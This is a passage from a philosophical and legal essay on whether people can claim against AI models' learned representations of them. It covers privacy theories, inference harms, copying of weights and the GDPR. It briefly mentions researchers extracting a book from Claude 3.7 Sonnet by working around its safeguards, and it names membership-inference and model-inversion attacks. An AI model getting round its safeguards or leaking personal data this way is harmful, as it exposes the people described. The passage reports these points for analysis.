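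Aslam and colleagues argue that encoding personal information in a model without the person's consent may itself be grounds for complaint, even if the information is guaranteed never to be used or shared. They compare the model to a state that collects detailed records of where its citizens go and promises never to use or share them. However reliable the promise, it would not satisfy citizens, because their objection is that the state should not have the information in the first place.

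The analogy is persuasive, but much of its force comes from features that Marrack's case lacks. To learn where people go, a state has to follow them or track their phones, which is objectionable whatever happens to the records. A state can also arrest people, and a promise from this government does not bind the next one, so it is hard to imagine the case without imagining the risk. If the state had photocopied a newspaper report and some council minutes and locked them in a vault, few people would mind. The analogy works much better for a model trained on stolen medical records. A patient could reasonably object to that model even if it stayed in a vault, because the company had no right to the records and has kept something it made from them.

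One could also rescue the second premise by adding to the list an interest in having a say over whether anyone makes a model of you. A sealed model would then affect Marrack by definition. But it is hard to say how her life goes worse if she never hears of the model and nothing ever comes of it, and the weaker this interest is, the less likely it is to put anyone under a duty.

### Whether a belief alone can wrong someone

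Philosophers have debated a similar case, the hurtful belief that nobody acts on. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that we can wrong people simply by what we believe about them ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). In their main example, you have struggled with drink for years but have been sober for eight months. At a reception a speaker spills wine on your sleeve, and when you get home your spouse smells it and concludes that you have been drinking. You feel wronged, even though the evidence supported her conclusion. Apologising for failing to ask first, or for the look on her face, would not help much if she still believed it. Basu and Schroeder infer that she wrongs you by what she believes, not by anything she did before or after.

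They take up two difficulties. We do not choose our beliefs as we choose our actions, so blaming someone for a belief might be like blaming a tornado for hitting your house. It is also puzzling how a belief could wrong anyone if the evidence justifies it. Their answer relies on moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations help determine how much evidence a belief needs. If your spouse's belief wrongs you, it is also unjustified, because with so much at stake she needed more evidence than a smell of wine.

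Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, find the example intuitive but reject the conclusion. They agree that your spouse may wrong you by blaming you or failing to hear you out, and they think such related acts and attitudes explain most of the intuition. Their main objection concerns probabilities. Suppose your spouse never quite believes that you are drinking, but her confidence in it rises from 0.1 to 0.8. You would feel much the same hurt and want much the same apology. Yet it is very hard to maintain that she should have ignored relevant evidence when she estimated a probability, and moral encroachment does little to support that claim. If a defender replies that morality can simply require us to believe against the evidence, your spouse would have to think something like "the evidence shows that he is drinking, but for his sake I believe that he isn't",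 which is barely coherent. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) replies to the probability objection by arguing that beliefs can wrong people but degrees of confidence cannot, because forming a belief closes the question, whereas adjusting a probability leaves it open.

If a belief can wrong the person it is about, perhaps a model's representation of someone can too, even if nobody sees or uses it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) discusses COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, an 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery, a 3. Ma and Valton agree that a judge who gave Borden a longer sentence because of the score would wrong her. One of them also finds it very intuitive that the score itself wronged her, but the other does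 not if nobody ever saw it or acted on it. They count something as a belief if it disposes a system to reason and act as though a proposition were true. For readers who doubt that programs have beliefs, they suggest the term "belief-like states".

The argument is harder to make for a language model than for COMPAS, which produced a definite score for a definite person. A language model mostly has dispositions to give one answer or another about Marrack. If five tries produce three different occupations for her, it is not clear that the model has any belief about what she does. Under the defence in *Belief, blame, and inquiry*, mere probabilities would not wrong her. The argument is stronger for Dorian, because his model brings up the fraud whatever the question is.

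Another difficulty is that the defenders mostly explain the wrong through relationships. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, start from how much we care how other people think of us, and Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, argues that our beliefs about one another partly make up our relationships. Your spouse's suspicion, for example, hurts because she is your spouse. Marrack has no relationship with a file of weights in a vault, and it is doubtful that she has one with a chatbot.

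The tornado comparison also fits a model better than it fits a spouse, because a model does not control what it learns. Its developer chooses the training data and decides whether to keep the weights, so if anyone wrongs Dorian, it is the developer, by training the model or by keeping it after he complains. Both are actions, and Enoch and Spectre do not dispute that actions can wrong people. A claim against the developer therefore does not depend on doxastic wronging, and the theory adds little to it.

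It may still help explain why some contents are worse than others to build into a model. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* defends a related view about groups. It argues that a model can be open to criticism for performing differently for systematically disadvantaged people, whatever happens downstream. This is a criticism of the model as a whole, though, and doesn't obviously give any one person a claim.

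### Other people's interests

The third premise, that some of these interests are weighty enough to create duties, depends on how they compare with everyone else's interests. Raz notes that the right to free speech doesn't include a right to libel people, because their interest in their reputation may defeat it completely. But free speech often defeats an interest in keeping something quiet.

Raz borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between three interests behind free speech: those of the speaker, the audience, and third parties who benefit from living in a society where people communicate freely. A developer that trains on Marrack's four pages has hardly any interest as a speaker, since it isn't trying to tell anyone about her. The audience's interest is much stronger. Many people ask chatbots about politicians and novelists, and a resident might ask about the planning dispute.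 Raz also observes that English common law usually defends free speech by appeal to the public interest, and that journalists have a right to protect their sources because this is useful to everyone else. By the same reasoning, a developer's freedom to learn about people would depend on its usefulness to the public. That freedom would be extensive for what a minister said in parliament, but it would offer very little protection for a model that has memorised Marrack's phone number.

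History is a harder case because nobody knows in advance what will matter. An essay in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, *…And if there was also a duty to forget*, concludes that individuals and societies should try to remember where they can, but accepts that in some times and places forgetting is the only safe choice. Basu, who thinks we often have a duty to forget things about people, says this duty gives way when the public needs to know, as when a whistleblower reveals misconduct. A general right to withdraw from models would probably appeal most to people with something to hide. But models are far from the only archive. If every model forgot Marrack, the newspaper would still have its report, just as it kept the announcements about Costeja González's house.

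Research gives developers a more limited excuse. Studies of what models retain about private people need some models that retain such information, but only a few, and researchers could keep those under restrictions. The studies therefore do not justify putting the same information into products that a billion people use.

Some people want to be represented in a model's weights. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, argues that people who stop publishing for fear of AI are erasing their facts, values and identity from the future. He would pay to have his website in training data, and he mentions that current models have a "Gwern" persona, which tends to appear when a conversation is about language models. The economist Tyler Cowen, in the 2025 newspaper column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, recommends writing for AI as probably the best chance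 of "intellectual immortality". He says models will have digested your work and "built a model of how you think", so your great-grandchildren could ask one for your opinion. He advises putting your thoughts on many subjects online, along with what upsets you and what you treasure.

Other writers would rather not be modelled. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the prospect of AI modelling him closely enough to recreate him gives him the creeps. He hates reading imitations of his style because they seem to him to pick out the quirks he likes least. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* concludes that anyone who wants AI to forget them would have to stop writing.

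The argument for a claim is compatible with the cases of Gwern and Cowen, because they could waive their claims. But their cases make the choice of default important. If developers had to ask first, their models would include only people who said yes. Gwern and Cowen would be among them, but Marrack almost certainly would not, because nobody would bother to ask a bookkeeper with four web pages. If people had to opt out instead, she would have to know that the model had learned about her. Stability AI let artists tag images for removal from the training set of a new version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but Aslam and colleagues object that this puts the burden on the artists.

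A person's wish to be included doesn't create a duty to include them either. Cowen may benefit if a company trains on his blog, but he can hardly complain if it doesn't. His interest seems to be the kind that, in Raz's account, gives others a reason to act without obliging them to.

These writers are also all thinking about what models will do. Gwern wants to shape future systems, Cowen wants his descendants to consult him, and Alexander dreads models' imitations of him. A copy of Gwern's website in a sealed model would be worthless to him, and a copy of Alexander's blog in one would at worst make Alexander uneasy.

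So the third premise looks fairly safe for some cases. A developer has a duty to act if it knows that its model generates text accusing Dorian of fraud, gives out Marrack's phone number, or reproduces Penhale's voice for any advertiser who asks, and no public interest weighs against this. But the developer might only have to stop the model from producing these outputs.

### Human memory and model weights

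Other people have something like a learned representation of us. Tulloch's biographer remembers thousands of details about her life and could probably write a passable paragraph in her manner. An impressionist who has listened to enough audiobooks can imitate Penhale's voice. Neither needed permission to learn this. Tulloch might have a claim against the biographer for publishing her medical history, and Penhale against the impressionist for selling the voice to an advertiser, but both would be claims over use. If people may acquire such knowledge freely, it is not obvious why a company should be barred from putting it into a model.

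We do sometimes owe it to people to forget, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Basu describes three kinds of forgetting. No-trace forgetting removes a memory entirely, archival forgetting lets it fade until it takes some effort to recover, and siloing keeps it from affecting what we infer or do. Basu thinks that if you search for a job candidate's publications and come across intimate photographs posted by a former partner, you should forget what you saw. She thinks a burglar who reads the papers on your desk should forget them too. In both cases it matters how the person got the information, as it did with the stolen medical records.

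But hardly anyone can forget such things on purpose, so in practice the duty amounts to siloing: you put the photographs out of your mind and judge the candidate on her work. The equivalent for a model is suppression, where the information stays in the weights but a filter or further training stops the model from using it. Basu's clearest example of no-trace forgetting concerns records rather than minds. American juvenile courts used to destroy files on young offenders so that the offenders could start adult life afresh. Basu also sets a limit, using Elena Ferrante's *My Brilliant Friend*, in which Lila wants to vanish without trace and her friend Elena responds by writing down everything she remembers of her. Basu thinks Lila cannot demand that Elena forget her whole existence.

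Aslam and colleagues reply that we excuse people from forgetting only because they can't do it, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A friend can't choose to forget the embarrassing episode, but a company can, at least in principle, retrain a model without chosen material. Stability AI was evidently able to do this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a new model trained without much of the explicit material in the old training data, though the company left in the work of artists who had objected. Aslam and colleagues argue that where stronger forgetting is possible, it may also be obligatory.

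This removes an excuse but doesn't give a reason for the duty. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, which Basu also discusses, a company can erase a person from someone's memory, and Clementine chooses to have Joel erased from hers. Even if such a company existed, it is hard to believe that Tulloch could make her biographer go there. The biographer is protected by people's strong interest in controlling their own minds, as well as by the inability to forget on demand. Trakas's survey of the field, *Ethics and Memory*, lists "freedom of memory" among its topics alongside the right to be forgotten.

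A company cannot appeal to this interest, because deleting its model's weights does not invade anybody's mind. Raz holds that a corporation's interests matter only because serving them serves other people, so a company's interest in keeping its model counts for only as much as the model is worth to users, employees and owners. This makes a duty to delete easier to justify than a duty to forget, though it still needs a reason in its favor.

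The best reasons have to do with copying. An impressionist can only be in one place at a time, and his skill dies with him, whereas Penhale's speaker embedding is a small file that anyone can duplicate for free. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of reaching somebody who will misuse it, the chance that at least one of 100 copies does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once a company has published its weights, nobody can recall them. Aslam and colleagues note that earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, with the artists' styles still in them, continue to circulate, so even the most thorough retraining does nothing about those copies. After publication, a claim over use may be worth very little, because Penhale would have to find and pursue each user separately. To protect him, a claim has to bind the developer earlier, when it decides whether to make or release the file.

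A published biography has most of these features too. Thousands of copies exist that nobody can recall, and a company owns the rights. Its subject usually has no claim to prevent it, although she can sue over something false. But a book cannot produce anything new, whereas a model tuned on Tulloch's novels will write a scene she never wrote, and a speech generator with Penhale's embedding will read out whatever the user types. Weights can imitate a person as an impressionist does, and they can be copied as easily as a book. That seems a real difference from both, but it matters mostly for imitation. For the planning dispute, a model does roughly what an unreliable newspaper archive would do, with some added risk of inference and invention.

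Raz's account allows for a claim that arises in this way. He distinguishes core rights from derivative ones, which exist because of some other right. He has no particular interest in walking on his hands, for example, and has a right to do so only because he has a right to personal liberty. Penhale's claim against the making of an embedding could similarly derive from his claim against misuse of his voice, together with the fact that copying makes misuse so hard to stop. It would be a claim over the representation itself, since it would forbid making or keeping the file, but it would lapse if controls on use worked well enough.

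How well they work depends on the case. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter requests and outputs, and correct the filter when it fails. Still, researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book by working around its safeguards, and Aslam and colleagues cite similar tricks as a reason to distrust suppression. But an occasional leak may call for better safeguards and compensation, not necessarily a new model. The copying argument also seems to support a duty not to publish weights, or to keep them secure, more directly than a duty not to have them.

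So someone can accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth, on the ground that a developer owes people only control over what the model outputs. This position is weak for a voice file that anyone can download, because nobody is left to control the outputs. It is much stronger for a model that was trained on four public pages about Hilda Marrack and never leaves the company's servers. To extend the fourth premise to her, a defender would need an interest of hers that the weights damage even when nobody uses them to say anything about her. The sealed model offered only one fairly clear example of such damage, where the developer should never have had the material, but Marrack's pages were public.

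## What theories of privacy imply

Privacy is an obvious interest to consider when asking what a stored model could damage, because people often feel that a company shouldn't hold their details, even if no one reads them. But philosophers and lawyers have disagreed for more than a century about what privacy is, and their theories lead to different conclusions about Hilda Marrack. Two situations show most of the differences.

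Suppose a popular chatbot runs on a model that has memorised a woman's phone number from council minutes. The right prompt would make the model output the number, but nobody has ever typed that prompt.

Suppose also that the model can work out something Marrack has never told anyone. Her aunt's obituary mentions a long illness and names Hilda as her brother's daughter. The results of the charity run show that Hilda ran in her aunt's memory to raise money for research into Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease. A parent who carries the gene has a 1 in 2 chance of passing it to each child. If the aunt had the disease, she very probably inherited it from one of her parents. In that case Marrack's father had a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it too, and Marrack has a 1 in 4 chance, before allowing for their ages and health. When a user asks about Marrack's health, the chatbot replies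 that she may carry the gene. Marrack has never taken the test, so she doesn't know whether she does.

### Publication

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis (1890), two Boston lawyers, wrote *The Right to Privacy* in response to instant photography and newspaper gossip. Courts already stopped people from publishing other people's private letters and diaries, usually on the ground that the writer owned them. Warren and Brandeis thought ownership explained this protection poorly. If a husband's diary mentions that he and his wife ate apart one evening, nobody may publish the page or report the fact in other words, so the law must protect more than the text. They called the underlying principle "inviolate personality" and argued that it also covers a person's appearance, sayings, acts and relationships.

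Warren and Brandeis describe the wrong as publication, so on their view Marrack has no complaint about the phone number as long as the chatbot never gives it out. They cite with approval an English judge's remark that if one of George III's physicians had kept a diary of what he saw during the king's illness, the court would not have let him print it in the king's lifetime. The judge did not suggest that the physician had to destroy the diary. Even if the chatbot did give out the number, Marrack's case would be weakened because the right they propose does not cover what people publish in municipal assemblies or, in many places, reports of it.

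Marrack's case against the Huntington's reply is better. Warren and Brandeis hold that neither truth nor the absence of malice is a defence, because the right is to prevent any depiction of private life. Marrack let the charity publish that she had run for her aunt, but she did not publish the conclusion the chatbot drew. One obstacle is that Warren and Brandeis doubted the law would give a remedy for spoken gossip, because it usually does too little damage. A chatbot's reply reaches one person at a time, as gossip does, but the chatbot will answer anyone who asks, which makes it more like a newspaper.

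### Control and access

In 1968 the American lawyer Charles Fried defined privacy as the control we have over information about ourselves. He did not think it was enough for others to know nothing about us, since that is true of someone alone on a desert island, who has no say in the matter. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the rival view that we lose privacy only when someone gets the information. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on the table of a stranger, who picked it up to keep it safe and has not opened it. He had no control over the diary during that time, but he thinks he lost no privacy.

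*Too Much Info* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2020) states the two accounts as conditions for violating someone's right to privacy. On the control account, a violation occurs if and only if a person involuntarily loses control over unwanted access to personal information about them. The access account also requires that someone actually access the information.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish several kinds of control. You have *republican* control over information if nobody else is able to get it, and *negative* control if you can stop anyone who tries. The diary's owner lost republican control as soon as the stranger picked it up, but he kept negative control because she never tried to read it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think control theorists should explain violations only by the loss of negative control. Control theorists can then agree with Macnish about the diary and disagree with him only where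 someone tries to get the information, the owner cannot prevent it, and the attempt fails by luck.

Such failures would be common with a chatbot, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a prompt produces Marrack's number once in 1,700 tries, a user who tries 100 times has about a 6% chance of getting it. A control theorist can say that the user has violated her right even if he never gets the number, whereas on Macnish's view he has only threatened to violate it.

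Neither view gives Marrack a complaint as long as nobody tries to get her number from the chatbot. The republican view of control would, because every user has been able to get it since the chatbot's launch. But her number was already in the minutes, where anybody could read it, so she had lost republican control before the company trained the model. If that loss is what wrongs her, her main complaint is against the council.

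Macnish thinks that losing control of information can still be harmful. In another version of his story, the stranger never opens the diary, but sees from the owner's face that it must contain something embarrassing and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner has lost no privacy but is much worse off. Macnish also points out that when you hold your own information, you decide what happens to it and suffer the harm if you make a mistake. Once somebody else holds it, they make the decisions and may profit, but the harm still falls on you. That describes a developer fairly well. It decides how thoroughly to test for memorised phone numbers and collects the subscription fees, while Marrack gets the unwanted calls. She could object to this before any leak, but she would be objecting to a risk, as in the argument from how easily weights can be copied.

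The Huntington's reply is awkward for both accounts. Marrack controlled the disclosure that she ran for her aunt, but not what people could infer from it, and she could not have kept the conclusion to herself because she did not know it. If she has a right to control whatever other people can work out, a neighbour who read both pages and remembered some school biology would violate it by drawing the same conclusion. The access account has a different problem, because a user gains information about her only if the reply is true. If her father was adopted, the chatbot has told the user nothing about her genes. She could still complain that the reply was false, but not that she had lost privacy.

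### Whether a machine can breach privacy

If privacy depends on access, it also matters who or what has access. In 2005, after news that the US National Security Agency had been monitoring communications without court orders, the judge Richard Posner wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy." Fried, despite his definition, asked whether impersonal screening by a computer truly violated anyone's privacy. If machine processing alone does not invade privacy, training does not breach Marrack's, since no person needs to read her four pages during training. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general and attributes the problem to how people use it.

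Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, offer a reason for this view. Most of us would mind a neighbour watching us through the window much more than her cat doing the same. They think this is because only the neighbour can attach meaning to what she sees, and that AI systems are more like the cat.

Müller (2009) argues in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines* that machine analysis leads to a breach of privacy whether or not the machine understands what it analyses. If it does, it breaches our privacy just as a person would. If it does not, a person has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches it. Müller needed the second case because, when he wrote, almost everyone agreed that computers understood nothing, and experts considered automated matches too unreliable to act on alone. That case is weaker now because an organisation can let software refuse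 a loan without anyone reading the file. Elliott and Soifer accept that such refusals do real damage, but they regard it as harm to a person's security, not their privacy. Marrack would probably care more about the refused loan than about the software's classification of the applicant.

The first half of the dilemma looks stronger than it did, because it is harder to be sure that nothing in a system understands an obituary if the system can explain what the obituary implies for a niece. The comparison with the cat also leaves out the model's ability to talk. A model that answers questions about Marrack in plain English is at least as much of a threat to her as an indiscreet neighbour, even if it understands no more than the cat does. But this is an objection to the model's answers, and someone who thinks machines cannot breach privacy could accept it.

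Other critics reject the distinction between human and machine readers altogether. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that collecting data can invade privacy even if no person looks at it. He cites the British spy agency GCHQ, which gathered millions of webcam images from Yahoo users. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* observes that European data protection law treats machine access like human access because it assumes that a human is ultimately in charge of any processing. That seems right about responsibility, since a company that sends software to gather pages has chosen to gather them, but it does not settle whether gathering them was wrong. The webcam users had kept their images private, whereas Marrack's charity put its results on a public website.

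### A cluster of other rights

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued against the control theory in 1975. If my neighbour invents a device that sees through walls, she wrote, I lose control over who can look at me, but he does not violate my right to privacy until he points it at my house. She also doubted that the right to privacy needs its own theory, because she saw it as a cluster of rights, each of which we can explain in some other way. On her view, if a neighbour uses an X-ray device to look at a picture in my safe, he wrongs me because owning the picture includes a right that others not look at it without my permission. She denied that anyone has a right that a particular fact about them stay unknown.

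On Thomson's view, Marrack can object to a model only if the developer violated some other right of hers. She doesn't own the council minutes, and nobody stole them. If the model had learned her number from a clinic's leaked files, she could point to a breach of confidence, and her complaint would naturally extend to anything the developer made from the files, even if nobody ever used it. Thomson's view therefore fits the case of the patient whose stolen medical records go into a sealed model. Under it, Marrack has no complaint about the Huntington's inference as such, because she has no right that people not know a fact about her, even one about her genes.

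Scanlon replied in the same year that the rights in the cluster do have a common basis, our interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. If he is right, a new kind of intrusion could create a new right, much as Raz thinks old rights can produce new duties. But it is not obvious what a model intrudes on when it learns from a public results page.

### Self-presentation

In 2015 the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argued that the right to privacy is based on our interest in a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to others. In his view, someone violates this right if they take away much of that control by changing our surroundings without good enough reason.

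Elliott and Soifer hold a similar theory. People show different sides of themselves to different people, which they can do only because they usually know more about themselves than others do. They also learn about themselves from how others react. Someone who wants to seem witty and never gets a laugh may conclude that he isn't witty. Elliott and Soifer think this feedback helps people become independent, and is a large part of why privacy is valuable.

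The theory explains well what is wrong with the Huntington's reply. Marrack may want her clients to see a reliable bookkeeper and only her closest friends to know how worried she is about her family. A client who has asked the chatbot sees a woman who may fall ill. Marrack can't respond, because she has no idea that the client knows, and she lacks her usual advantage of knowing more about herself than other people do.

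Elliott and Soifer also describe a woman who has to cross a public place with nothing but a small towel, and suggest that she might do best to wrap it round her head. By the same reasoning, a model does not harm Marrack by encoding how Huntington's runs in families, provided it does not connect this with her name.

The phone number is a different case. If nobody ever gets the stored information, nobody can form an impression of Marrack from it, so Elliott and Soifer think storing it creates only a risk to privacy. One could try to extend Marmor's account by arguing that if everyone knows a chatbot will answer questions about anyone, Marrack's surroundings have changed before anybody asks about her, and she may start to behave more cautiously. But that would be an objection to offering such a chatbot to the public, and one memorised phone number hardly reduces her control over how people see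 her.

### Flows and settings

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which KC and colleagues apply to AI, a flow of information breaches privacy if it breaks the norms of its social setting. Every setting has norms about who may pass what kind of information to whom, and on what terms, so privacy doesn't reduce to secrecy or control. If you tell your doctor about a symptom, she may tell a specialist but not your employer.

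Under contextual integrity, training itself can be a wrong, because it moves information out of the setting where it was shared. Whether it is a wrong depends on that setting. Patients expect their details to go only to the people treating them, so a developer that trains on a clinic's files breaks the clinic's norms even if it never releases the model. Council minutes are a much less clear case. Residents expect neighbours and journalists to read them, and by now probably expect search engines to index them, but nobody had any expectations about language models when the clerk typed Marrack's number. Nissenbaum also allows that a new practice may be justified even if it breaks an old norm. This makes sense, but it means that people who disagree about AI will probably also disagree about whether a flow of information is appropriate.

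KC and colleagues think memorisation needs a legal justification from the start, even if nobody has extracted the information. But they think the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes available, or possible to infer, outside its original setting.

### Harm by combination

The Huntington's reply combines an obituary, a list of runners and a rule from a biology textbook, and nobody would object to any of them alone. Northeastern Global News' *Five ways LLMs expose your personal data* (2025) considers risks from inference and aggregation more sinister than leaks of memorised text. KC and colleagues try to define, with three conditions, the harm that such combinations can do. Each step must be lawful on its own, every step must be necessary for the harm, and the whole chain must take information out of the setting in which the person shared it, against that setting's norms and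 with a real effect on the person.

In their main example, X has recovered from cancer and lives in a country where the law lets survivors keep an old diagnosis from insurers. X tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores this. Later X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance form. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. X submits the form, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk. Separate reviews would find the chatbot's memory secure and the insurer's software accurate. Information passes between the two companies only through X.

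One could object that the harm has an ordinary cause, which is that the chatbot used health notes to fill in an insurance form. KC and colleagues consider a version of this objection and answer that current purpose rules do not clearly forbid such use, because "personalised assistance" covers both conversations. But their remedy suggests that the objection has some force. They want systems to record the setting in which a person shared each fact and to check it before using the fact elsewhere. That could work for stored notes, but it is hard to see how it could work for weights, which contain no separate item to label.

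Keeping Marrack's pages out of the training data would not prevent the harm if the chatbot can search the web, because it can find the obituary and the results when someone asks about her. The harm then does not depend on the learned representation, so the second condition fails for that representation. Marrack needs a chatbot that declines to speculate about a private person's health.

### A right to reasonable inferences

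In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a new legal right to deal with inferences like this. It would cover inferences that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify, when an organisation uses them for important decisions. The organisation would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person could challenge the result afterwards.

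Suppose an insurer uses the chatbot's reply to raise Marrack's premium. It might defend the 1 in 4 figure as accurate, since genetics implies that figure if the family history is right. It would have more trouble showing that running for charity in memory of an aunt is an acceptable basis for charging her more. So the right could protect her against a correct inference, which a rule about accuracy alone would not.

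The obvious objection is that people draw such inferences about one another all the time. A friend who reads the obituary and the results may reach the same conclusion as the chatbot, and may bring food because of it. A biographer of Frances Tulloch has to guess at her motives from letters. If everyone had a right that others draw only justified inferences about them, friends and biographers would owe explanations for their thoughts and would have to avoid some conclusions that the evidence supports. Moral encroachment faces a similar objection.

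Wachter and Mittelstadt can answer that their right binds organisations making important decisions, which have power over people that friends lack. This seems a good answer, but it makes the right a claim over use. The right would be hard to extend to a general model that has not yet answered any question, because the developer would have to justify in advance every conclusion the model might reach about anybody. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* recommends regulating the ability to infer as well as the data. But the ability that produces the reply about Marrack also lets a worried niece ask about her own chances, and removing the four pages from training would not change that ability.

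### Information as part of the person

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2005 that a person's information makes them who they are. In his view, the "my" in "my information" is more like the one in "my body" than the one in "my car". He concluded that a breach of privacy is an attack on the person, closer to kidnapping than to theft.

On this view it doesn't matter much whether anyone reads the phone number. If the number is part of Marrack, the developer has copied part of her, and she has a claim against the model's existence. Drawing conclusions about her genes would be worse, because her genes are closer to who she is, and a false conclusion would add something to her that isn't hers.

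One problem with Floridi's view is that it implies her friends' memories and the newspaper's archive also contain pieces of her. He need not say that all copying is an attack, but he then needs some way to tell which copying is, and the other theories already offer several, such as the norms of the setting or the other rights it breaks. A phone number is also a poor candidate for part of anyone's identity, since she could change it tomorrow and be the same person. His view is more plausible for an object made from one person in particular, such as a detailed embedding of Joel Penhale's voice.

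The table sets out what each theory implies for the two situations and for the representation itself.

| Theory | Number the model has never given out | Reply that Marrack may carry the gene | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and Brandeis | No wrong | Wrong if it counts as publication | Use |
| Republican control | Wrong once users could get it | Unclear | Representation |
| Negative control | Wrong only when someone tries to get it | Unclear | Use |
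| Access | Risk, but no breach | Breach if true and someone reads it | Use |
| Thomson's cluster | No wrong unless the developer broke another right | No wrong in itself | Use, or representation if the source was improper |
| Self-presentation | Risk, but no breach | Breach when someone reads it | Use |
| Contextual integrity | Depends on the norms of the source | Breach if it breaks norms about health information | Either |
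| Floridi | Wrong | Wrong | Representation |

When the fact about Marrack came from a public page, only republican control and Floridi's view clearly give her a claim over the model's representation of her. They would seem to give her a similar claim against a library that keeps the council minutes. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to prefer Thomson's or Nissenbaum's view, on which the claim depends on how the developer got the material. On either view, a patient whose clinic leaked her file could object to a model that nobody runs, but Marrack could not object until somebody asked the model about her.

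## Whether model weights are personal data

Hilda Marrack had a weak case under most theories of privacy because the pages about her were public. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also covers public information about people, and an organisation needs a legal ground even to store it. If a model's weights are personal data about Marrack, the developer has to justify keeping the model as well as using it, which gives her a claim over the representation itself.

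She would also have rights over the model. She could ask the developer what it holds about her (Article 15 of the GDPR) and have errors corrected (Article 16). In some circumstances she could demand erasure (Article 17) or object to further processing (Article 21). If the weights are not personal data, she has these rights only over the training files and particular answers. The developer would have to stop its chatbot from giving out her phone number, but it could keep a model capable of producing it.

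Nolte, Finck and Meding argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) that some models are personal data, and that anyone who uploads, downloads, stores or fine-tunes such a model therefore needs a legal ground each time. Fines for the most serious breaches of the GDPR go up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

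### "Relating to" and "identifiable"

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". It protects only living people, so Marrack's late aunt has no rights under it, but the obituary is also information about Marrack.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what "relating to" means in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers were about accounting, but they showed how much he knew, the examiners used them to judge him, and the result could affect his career. The examiners' comments related to him too, because the definition of personal data covers opinions as well as facts.

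Such links are easy to find in an object made to represent one person. The numbers in Joel Penhale's speaker embedding describe his voice, and a company keeps them to imitate him. The weights of a general model are a harder case. Nobody trained the model to assess Marrack, so she would have to show that some of what the weights encode is about her or affects her.

Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) shows that the same data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The EU agency for failing banks had wound up the Spanish bank Banco Popular and invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the list that matched the two.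 The court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which could look up the names, but might not be personal data for Deloitte, if it had no reasonable way to find out who had written them.

A prompt is a model's nearest equivalent to the list of names. Deloitte did not have the list, but anyone who has heard of Marrack can type her name into a chatbot. However, they can't tell whether the reply comes from anything the model learned about her.

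### From attacks on models to the Hamburg paper

Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that some models might be personal data because information about people can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. They wrote before chatbots were common and relied on two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker who already knows something about a person uses the model to work out more. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a person's record was in the training data, which is revealing if all the records came from, say, an addiction clinic. Nolte and colleagues report that Veale and colleagues compare the data in such a model to pseudonymised data, like the coded comments that Deloitte received. The argument applies only to models open to attack.

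In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which concludes that language models store no personal data. The argument starts from tokens, the fragments into which models split text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about anybody. The model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", German for "effort"), which is a fact about written German rather than about any woman called Mia Müller.

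The Hamburg authority then compares the fragments with what the Court of Justice has recognised as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something of theirs, which tokens and the learned relationships between them do not do. The authority concludes that nothing in the weights relates to anyone, whatever means of identification people have. On this view, storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, people have rights only over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and a company may use a model that its developer trained unlawfully.

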